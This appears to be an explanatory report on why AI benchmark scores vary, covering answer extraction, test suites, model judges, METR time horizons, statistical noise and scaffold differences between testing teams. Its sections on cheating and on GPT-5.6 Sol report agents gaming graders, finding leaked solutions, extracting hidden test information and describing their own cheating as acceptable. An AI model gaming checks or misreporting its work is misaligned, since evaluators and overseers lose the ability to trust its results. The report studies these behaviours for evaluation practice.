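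The closest-spelling rule can give marks to a reply that doesn't answer the question. On MMAD, a benchmark about industrial inspection, a model was asked whether a part was defective and replied, "The object is a nail." The grader matched this to "Yes" and marked it correct.

Hasan and Lwowski applied different fallback rules to the same stored replies from five small open models. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% on MMAD with the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2% respectively. The other three models scored the same either way because they always gave a clear letter, so the problem might never show up on a leaderboard of strong models.

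Neither rule for scoring the replies that the script could not read was accurate. In 110 of these replies, the models chose an option in only 23%, but the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong would also be unfair, because 17% gave the right answer in words.

Reasoning models pose a different problem. They often repeat the options while working through a question, so the script finds several letters. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking always gave a readable answer, but it scored 78.4% when the script took the last letter and 68.9% when it took the first. MMAD's published code includes both kinds of script.

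*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) found even larger effects in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Primus-Merged, a model specialised for security, scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the stored answer exactly and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with that answer. Another benchmark left unreadable replies out of the average. Gemma-4 gave only two readable replies to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100% instead of 0.2%. With standardised prompts, settings and grading, it scored 70.9%.

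On a third benchmark, the evaluation software allowed five tokens per answer, fewer than the host's minimum of 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The grader then searched the error messages for letters and gave the model a score of 0.3%. Raising the limit to 16 tokens brought the score to 81.4%.

These are extreme cases. The choice of extraction rule changed the scores of eight of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested, but the median change among those eight was only 1.3 points. An evaluator can catch the worst errors by reading a few raw replies whenever a score looks implausible and by reporting how many replies the grader could not parse.

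### Test suites

For programming tasks, the grader usually runs hidden tests, which can be too strict or too lenient. Two projects measured the effect by running new tests on code that agents had already written.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for less common programming languages, repaired the tests for 63 tasks without changing the task descriptions, then rescored three solutions per task from Claude Opus 5.5. The average success rate rose by 38.1 percentage points. The increase is this large partly because all 63 tasks had tests that needed repair, so it does not show how much repairs would change scores on an ordinary benchmark.

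By contrast, stricter tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The new tests rejected about one in five solutions that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues conclude that the rejected solutions were wrong, but if any of the new tests were too strict, they would exaggerate the drop.

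### A second model as judge

Some work, such as a written proof or a long session on a website, has no single answer that a script can check, so evaluators often have a second language model judge it. A model judge can also help with short answers. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that on MMLU, pattern matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, while human graders and a language model both ranked Qwen higher.

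Judges can disagree a great deal, however. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares several on 292 attempts by agents to complete tasks on websites, of which human experts had labelled 32% successful. Kev-4B, a specialised decision model, recognised 88.0% of the real successes (its recall), but only 65.3% of the attempts it accepted were real successes (its precision). The ordinary language-model judges were stricter, with recall of 35–65% and precision of 77–89%. The success rate that a team would publish from a judge's verdicts is

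$$\text{published rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

A team would publish about 43% for these attempts with Kev-4B as judge, and between 13% and 15% with the strictest judge.

A judge may also be more lenient with some agents than with others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines 1,106 similar attempts by four agents and finds that judges wrongly accept more failures from stronger agents. A judge based on GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts, depending on the agent. Experts put the true success rates of the weakest and strongest agents at 17.0% and 33.0%. If the lowest acceptance rate was for the weakest agent and the highest was for the strongest, the judge's mistakes would add about 4 points to the weakest agent's score and 12 to the strongest's. This would widen the gap between them from 16 points to 24, before allowing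 for any successes the judge wrongly rejected.

Other evaluators have found that the choice of judge hardly matters. On *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, three judges agreed on 94.1% of items. Switching judges changed the pass rate by at most 2.4 points, and all three ranked the agents in the same order as human graders did.

The difference may come from how many attempts are hard to classify. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that 60 judge designs classified answers with an average accuracy of 96.5%. Yet two designs that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. More detailed instructions made judges stricter, while changing their reasoning effort had no effect.

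Mathematical proofs are harder to score. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level proofs, some judges kept accepting proofs that human experts had rejected. They often wrote in their analysis that a proof had a serious flaw, then gave it a passing mark.

### Cheating

An agent with a command line or web access may find a way to pass the check without doing the task. Evaluators call this cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

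The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used a language model to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and people then confirmed each successful case. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) divides the cases into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds an answer it should not have been able to see, such as a published solution or a later version of the software it has to repair. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic check without solving the problem.

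Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were at least 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known security flaws. Some agents produced the effect the grader checks for without using the intended flaw. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so faults in those tasks probably explain much of the higher rate.

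CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Its search may have missed some cases, and the records mostly come from models released by mid-2025.

AISI has since looked for cheating in its own hacking challenges, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently try more often. The 14.1% rate is not comparable with CAISI's figures because AISI counts any attempt to break a task's rules or go outside its scope, while CAISI counts only successes.

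Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge those results contain no successful cheating. A team that skipped this step could report a higher score from the same transcripts. CAISI's *Background* points out that loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because they disadvantage a model that does the task as intended.

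### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizons depend on how it scores each attempt and on the statistical model that turns the scores into one figure. METR starts with about 230 tasks and the time each takes a skilled person. For most tasks, it pays people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, and it estimates the time for the rest. An AI agent then attempts each task several times.

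METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply the curve falls. When $t=h$, the chance of success is 50%. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. The horizon refers to human working time. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a human would.

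The calculation chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely, by maximising

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\ln P+(1-S)\ln(1-P)\big]$$

where $S$ is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task. The weight $w$ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that a large group of similar tasks does not dominate. Once METR has the curve, it can also calculate the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

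$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR fits one curve to all tasks, so results at one task length affect the estimate at another. Its original estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's complete failure on the few tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

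### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which how it treated cheating made a very large difference to the result. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

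| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. Its tasks are all under 30 hours long, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR's intervals are generally wide because it has few long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative tasks.

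Suppose an agent attempts a long task eight times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 75% if cheating counts as success. If the agent cheats all eight times, the three rules give 0%, no result and 100%.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is the best way to estimate how often an agent will do a job as asked, since a program that only fools the tests is useless to a customer who wants working software. It also allows comparison with METR's earlier figures, and gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 12 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But it can understate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

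Discarding the cheating attempts is meant to estimate what the model would achieve if it never cheated. This can mislead, just as leaving out refused questions can. If the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve, the 71-hour estimate is too high. Closing the loopholes, stating the rules clearly and rerunning the tasks where it cheated would give a better estimate. METR believes that the wording of instructions influences how often models cheat.

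Counting cheating as success gives an upper limit on the tasks the model might have completed honestly. The attempts in which it cheated are direct evidence that it can get round automatic checks, which matters to anyone who relies on such checks to control an agent. However, hours of human software work are a poor unit for that skill, so the 270-hour figure has little meaning even for this purpose.

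The standard 11.3-hour estimate could be falsely reassuring if used alone to make a safety decision. METR instead considered benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research.

### A correction without new runs

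A summary figure can change even if every attempt keeps the same score. On 3 March 2026, METR lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. It did not rerun the models.

The old calculation subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$ when choosing the best curve. Statisticians use penalties like this to avoid fitting noise, but here it made every curve too shallow. A strong model solves most of the tasks in the suite, so much of the data comes from tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore made strong models' 50% horizons too long. It tended to make weak models' 50% horizons too short, and it generally lowered 80% horizons.

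Other reasonable choices also change the summary figures. In a METR analysis of Opus 4.6, counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallow, and removing them lets it fall more steeply.

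Using only METR's private tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%.

Errors in the human times may matter too. One rough adjustment for them lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a quarter to two-fifths, though METR's researcher stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Most of the alternative calculations stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, and the researcher considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. In January 2026, a main author of METR's original time-horizon paper had already warned that many people overstate the precision of these figures.

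### Averages, best runs and best settings

Evaluators also have to decide how to combine repeated attempts. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A team could truthfully report that GPT-5 solved about 33% of these tasks every time or about 67% at least once. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed group, its average success rate was about 50%.

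The average score across attempts estimates how often a single attempt will succeed. The share of tasks that an agent solves every time is more useful to someone who wants to run the agent unsupervised. The best run shows whether the agent can solve a task at all. On the 63 repaired Longtail-SWE tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B averaged 31.0% per attempt but solved 68.3% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

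When Epoch AI has a model's scores from several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort or different hosts, its Capabilities Index uses the highest score on each benchmark. Epoch AI combines scores only from models with the same name and release date, so a later version of GPT-4o cannot raise an earlier version's score.

Epoch AI's rule is meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do. An average across settings would be a poor substitute, because it would depend on how many weak settings were tested. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra's six scores on ARC-AGI-3 average about 45%, but the highest is 62.7%. However, the rule favours models that evaluators have tested in more ways, as does a search for the best scaffold. It also does not suit a customer who plans to run a model at a cheaper setting and needs the score for that setting.

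The index also adjusts for guessing. If random guessing would score $g$ and a model scores $s$, a simple adjustment is

$$s' = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

With four options, $g$ is 25%, so a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. If one team reported the adjusted score and another reported the raw score, identical results would appear 12.5 points apart.

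## Chance, and when two results really differ

Two teams can test the same model with the same protocol and still publish different scores by chance. It makes sense to check whether the gap is bigger than chance would usually produce before looking for a cause in the scaffold or the grading.

Chance affects a score in two ways. A test contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked, and the model might have scored higher or lower on an equally good selection. The model may also answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise.

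Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. If it answers $n$ unrelated questions $K$ times each, the variance of its average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

where $\text{Var}(p_i)$ comes from the choice of questions and the other term from variation between runs. Adding questions reduces both, while repeating them reduces only the variation between runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which $p_i$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Answering each question twice then cuts the variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

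If two teams give a model the same questions, the choice of questions can't explain why their scores differ. That choice matters if the teams used different questions, or if a reader wants to generalise from the test to the ability it is meant to measure. Published error bars don't always cover both the choice of questions and the variation between repeated runs. According to Wang, Terminal-Bench's error bars are based on repeated runs alone.

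### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

An evaluator might try to remove the variation between runs by setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The replies can still vary because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

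Running a language model involves an enormous number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why their order changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the sums depends on the batch's size. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the rounding in an evaluator's request.

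Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers continued with different words.

Thinking Machines Lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of the sums fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical, but in a separate speed test that software took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that this fix still gives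 different results on different types of processor.

These differences can change scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common low-precision number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would show about the same variation. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. A more precise format reduced the standard deviations to 0 and 0.12 points, respectively.

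Even if temperature 0 made runs identical, Miller advises against using it just to reduce noise. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, the model would then get each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, $\text{Var}(p_i)$, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run stays the same, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions.

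### Is 80% better than 74%?

When a model answers each question once, the two parts of the variance add up to $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the model's average chance of success. The standard error is the square root of that:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, evaluators use the measured score for $p$. About 95% of the time, the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the average score the model would get over many similar tests.

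When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Treating the two ends of that range as one independent run each, the standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times0.26}{198}}\approx 3.1\text{ points},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{198}}\approx 2.8\text{ points}$$

The standard error of the difference combines them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{3.1^2+2.8^2}\approx 4.2\text{ points},\qquad z=\frac{80-74}{4.2}\approx 1.4$$

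By convention, a difference is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96, which here requires a gap of about 8.3 points. Even if the settings made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 6 points or more in about 16% of such comparisons. That percentage would be higher here because these two scores were chosen as the highest and lowest of several.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +14 points, so a large advantage is still possible.

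Evaluators can also check for noise by comparing a model with itself, since any difference between two samples from the same model must be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this step as a "null test". Epoch AI's repeated runs with a single implementation served the same purpose.

Small tests can miss real differences. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a comparison with 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, or 7.5 points if each answers every question ten times. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same reliability would take nearly 1,000 questions, even with no variation between runs.

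### Comparing the same questions

The calculation for 74% and 80% treats the runs as independent, but both used the same 198 questions. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question. Questions that both runs get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap, however hard they are.

Suppose one run gets 146 questions right and the other 158. Let $b$ be the number that only the higher-scoring run got right and $c$ the number that only the other got right, so $b-c=12$. The paired standard error is

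$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Two unrelated runs with these scores would disagree on about 70 questions, and the formula would give a standard error of 4.2 points, the same as before. But if the two runs disagree on only 20 questions, with $b=16$ and $c=4$, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and $z$ rises to 2.7, so the same 6-point gap is statistically significant. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell which case applies, so teams need to publish their results for each question.

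Pairing, which means comparing two models question by question, removes much of the noise from the choice of questions because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Averaging repeated answers to each question removes noise between runs. Wang shows the effect of both methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that score about 50%.

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
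|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeated answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over repeated answers | 2–4 points |

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For scores of 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is about 3 points, so the 6-point difference gives a $z$ of about 2, close to the threshold for significance. This rule is rough, and Wang tested it only on measures of correctness.

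### Related questions

The usual formula assumes that questions are unrelated. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about it provide less information than ten about different passages.

The remedy is to treat each group of related questions as a unit, or cluster. If every cluster has $m$ questions and the scores within a cluster have a correlation of $r$, the standard error becomes approximately

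$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\text{SE}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$$

Miller used a more general version of this on real results from Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for clustering tripled its standard error. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

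Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster, so ten answers to each of 198 questions give a less precise score than one answer to each of 1,980 different questions. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, treating the repeated answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points, when the correct figure is 2.2. Reworded versions of one question form a cluster too.

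### Ten runs of the same agent

Agents take many steps, which gives small differences more chances to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and tested each combination at the model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran every configuration ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

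The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at recommended temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
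| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, single runs of two equally good agents would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time and by at least 3 points about a sixth of the time, and many claimed improvements are of this size.

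At the recommended temperatures, the standard deviations are smaller than the 1.7 to 2.2 points that $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives for these scores. The formula also includes variation from the choice of tasks, and every run used the same tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation for any of the six combinations, but it greatly lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score. With nano-agent, the model scored 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, a gap far too large to be chance. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that randomness helps this model explore solutions, though they did not test that explanation separately. Devstral-2's scores did not change significantly, perhaps partly because its recommended temperature was already close to 0. A team that sets every model to 0 for consistency could therefore greatly lower one model's score without significantly changing another's.

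Bjarnason and colleagues also looked at where two attempts at the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference came at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very early in a long attempt. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

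The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, and the difference to be detected, $\Delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level, each agent needs about

$$2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, that is 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. These runs would establish which agent is better on the same 500 tasks. They would not establish that it is better at programming in general, because repeats do not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

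### A few hard tasks

Long tasks are expensive to create, so estimates for the strongest agents often depend on very few of them. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer.

METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap, refitting the curve to many random samples of its results. In the simplest version, each sample would have 228 tasks, with repeats allowed. A sample would contain five of the longest tasks on average, but about one in eight would contain two or fewer, and about as many would contain eight or more. If the model did unusually well or badly on those tasks, the estimate could change a lot from sample to sample. The interval also extends further above the estimate than below it, because the suite has few tasks hard enough to show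 where the model's ability ends. The interval's upper limit of 55 hours is longer than any task METR has.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar problem at shorter lengths. METR first put the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of METR's researchers wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

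More attempts at the same tasks would help only a little. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the suite METR used in 2025, so a model's attempts in that range, about 112 in total, all come from those 14 tasks.

Adding tasks helps more. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. This made the intervals for recent models much narrower. However, METR has measured how long people take on only 5 of those 31 and has estimated the times for the rest. Resampling the tasks does not reveal errors in those estimates.

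A single success can be strong evidence. Wang gives the example of a model solving an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. The model could hardly have guessed the answer, so the success shows that it can do at least that task. A failure on such a problem provides almost no information, because nearly everyone expected it. Once models start to solve some of these problems, a claim that one model is better than another needs the usual statistics.

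### What an error bar leaves out

An error bar describes how much a score would vary by chance if a team kept its protocol the same. It does not cover the effect of choosing a different protocol. In Bjarnason and colleagues' results for Devstral-2 at its recommended temperature, the model's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points with the nano-agent scaffold and 1.5 with R2E-Gym, so a team using either scaffold could have reported a precise result. But the averages were 63.5% and 34.9%, almost 29 points apart.

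More runs would make both of those averages more precise without bringing them closer together. More runs also wouldn't remove differences caused by scoring choices. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as failures, the resulting interval did not include the estimate it got by discarding those attempts.

Teams can measure some of this extra uncertainty by repeating an evaluation with different prompts, scaffolds or graders, but few published error bars include it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 paper by Solomon Messing, who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40–60% too small. The corrected standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. In the GPQA-Diamond example, even the $z$ of 2.7 for a significant paired difference could then fall below 1.96.

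## What happened when several teams tested the same model

Teams that test the same model independently usually differ in several settings, whereas a controlled experiment changes one at a time. Comparing the teams' scores therefore shows how much results vary in practice, but seldom why they vary.

### Developers and independent testers

On a simple test, developers and outsiders have mostly agreed. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA-Diamond, the 198 science questions, with the results of its own runs. It chose one model from each of eight developers, the best one it had tested, and took the published score from release papers, blog posts or model pages. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For each model, it calculated

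$$z = \frac{\text{published score} - \text{Epoch AI's score}}{\text{standard error of Epoch AI's score}}$$

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 0.3 |
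| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | −1.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but that alone is weak evidence against overstatement, because a developer could have overstated its score by about 4 to 6 points without producing a significant difference. Stronger evidence is that the scores reported by the seven developers were on average only 1.1 points above Epoch AI's. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, and it found no sign that developers had raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many answers. The study covers one model per developer and a benchmark that needs no tools, so it provides little evidence about agents.

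A much larger gap appeared on FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had announced. Each difference could have contributed to the gap, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

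#### SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests leave more choices to the evaluator. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, starting with o3-mini, OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it averaged o3-mini's score over four trials. Google averaged Gemini 3's score over ten trials and seems to have used all 500 tasks.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes an evaluation that uses 484 tasks, a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools, no network access, and a token limit that models rarely reach. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly when it retested key models. Its earlier figures had therefore understated what those models could do.

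According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 still scored lower in Epoch AI's test (68%) than in OpenAI's (76.3%) after the upgrade. The 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out cannot explain the gap, since solving all of them would have raised GPT-5.1's score only to 69%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is nearly three times its standard error if each team ran its tasks once.

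gu-log blames the scaffold, which is plausible given the scaffold effects in controlled experiments. But it cites no run of GPT-5.1 in which only the scaffold changed, and it does not give the reasoning effort or number of attempts behind OpenAI's figure.

#### SWE-bench Pro

CAIS, a research nonprofit, tested the scaffold explanation. It ran models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives every model only a command line. OpenAI's models scored well below the figures OpenAI had reported, so CAIS ran them again with Codex, OpenAI's own product.

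| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not listed | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not listed | 51.6% |

Switching to Codex closed 58% of the gap for GPT-5.4, 77% for the mini model and 98% for the nano model. The remaining differences of up to 3.7 points could be due to chance or to something else in the set-up. For example, CAIS hid the project's history and blocked GitHub after finding that agents with a command line could look up the real repair in either place. A team that did neither could get higher scores.

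Anthropic's models did about as well with Terminus-2 as in Anthropic's own tests, or slightly better. This reverses the order of the two leading models. Opus 4.6 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in CAIS's Terminus-2 runs but 4 points behind in the developers' own figures.

### Three versions of Terminal-Bench

The same pattern may explain a gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. According to clauday's *GPT-5.5 kills the benchmark*, OpenAI's launch figures were 82.7% for GPT-5.5 and 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Vals AI, an independent testing company, lists 73.2% and 68.5% with Terminus-2 on its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard. The two sources differ by 9.5 points on OpenAI's model and 0.9 points on Anthropic's.

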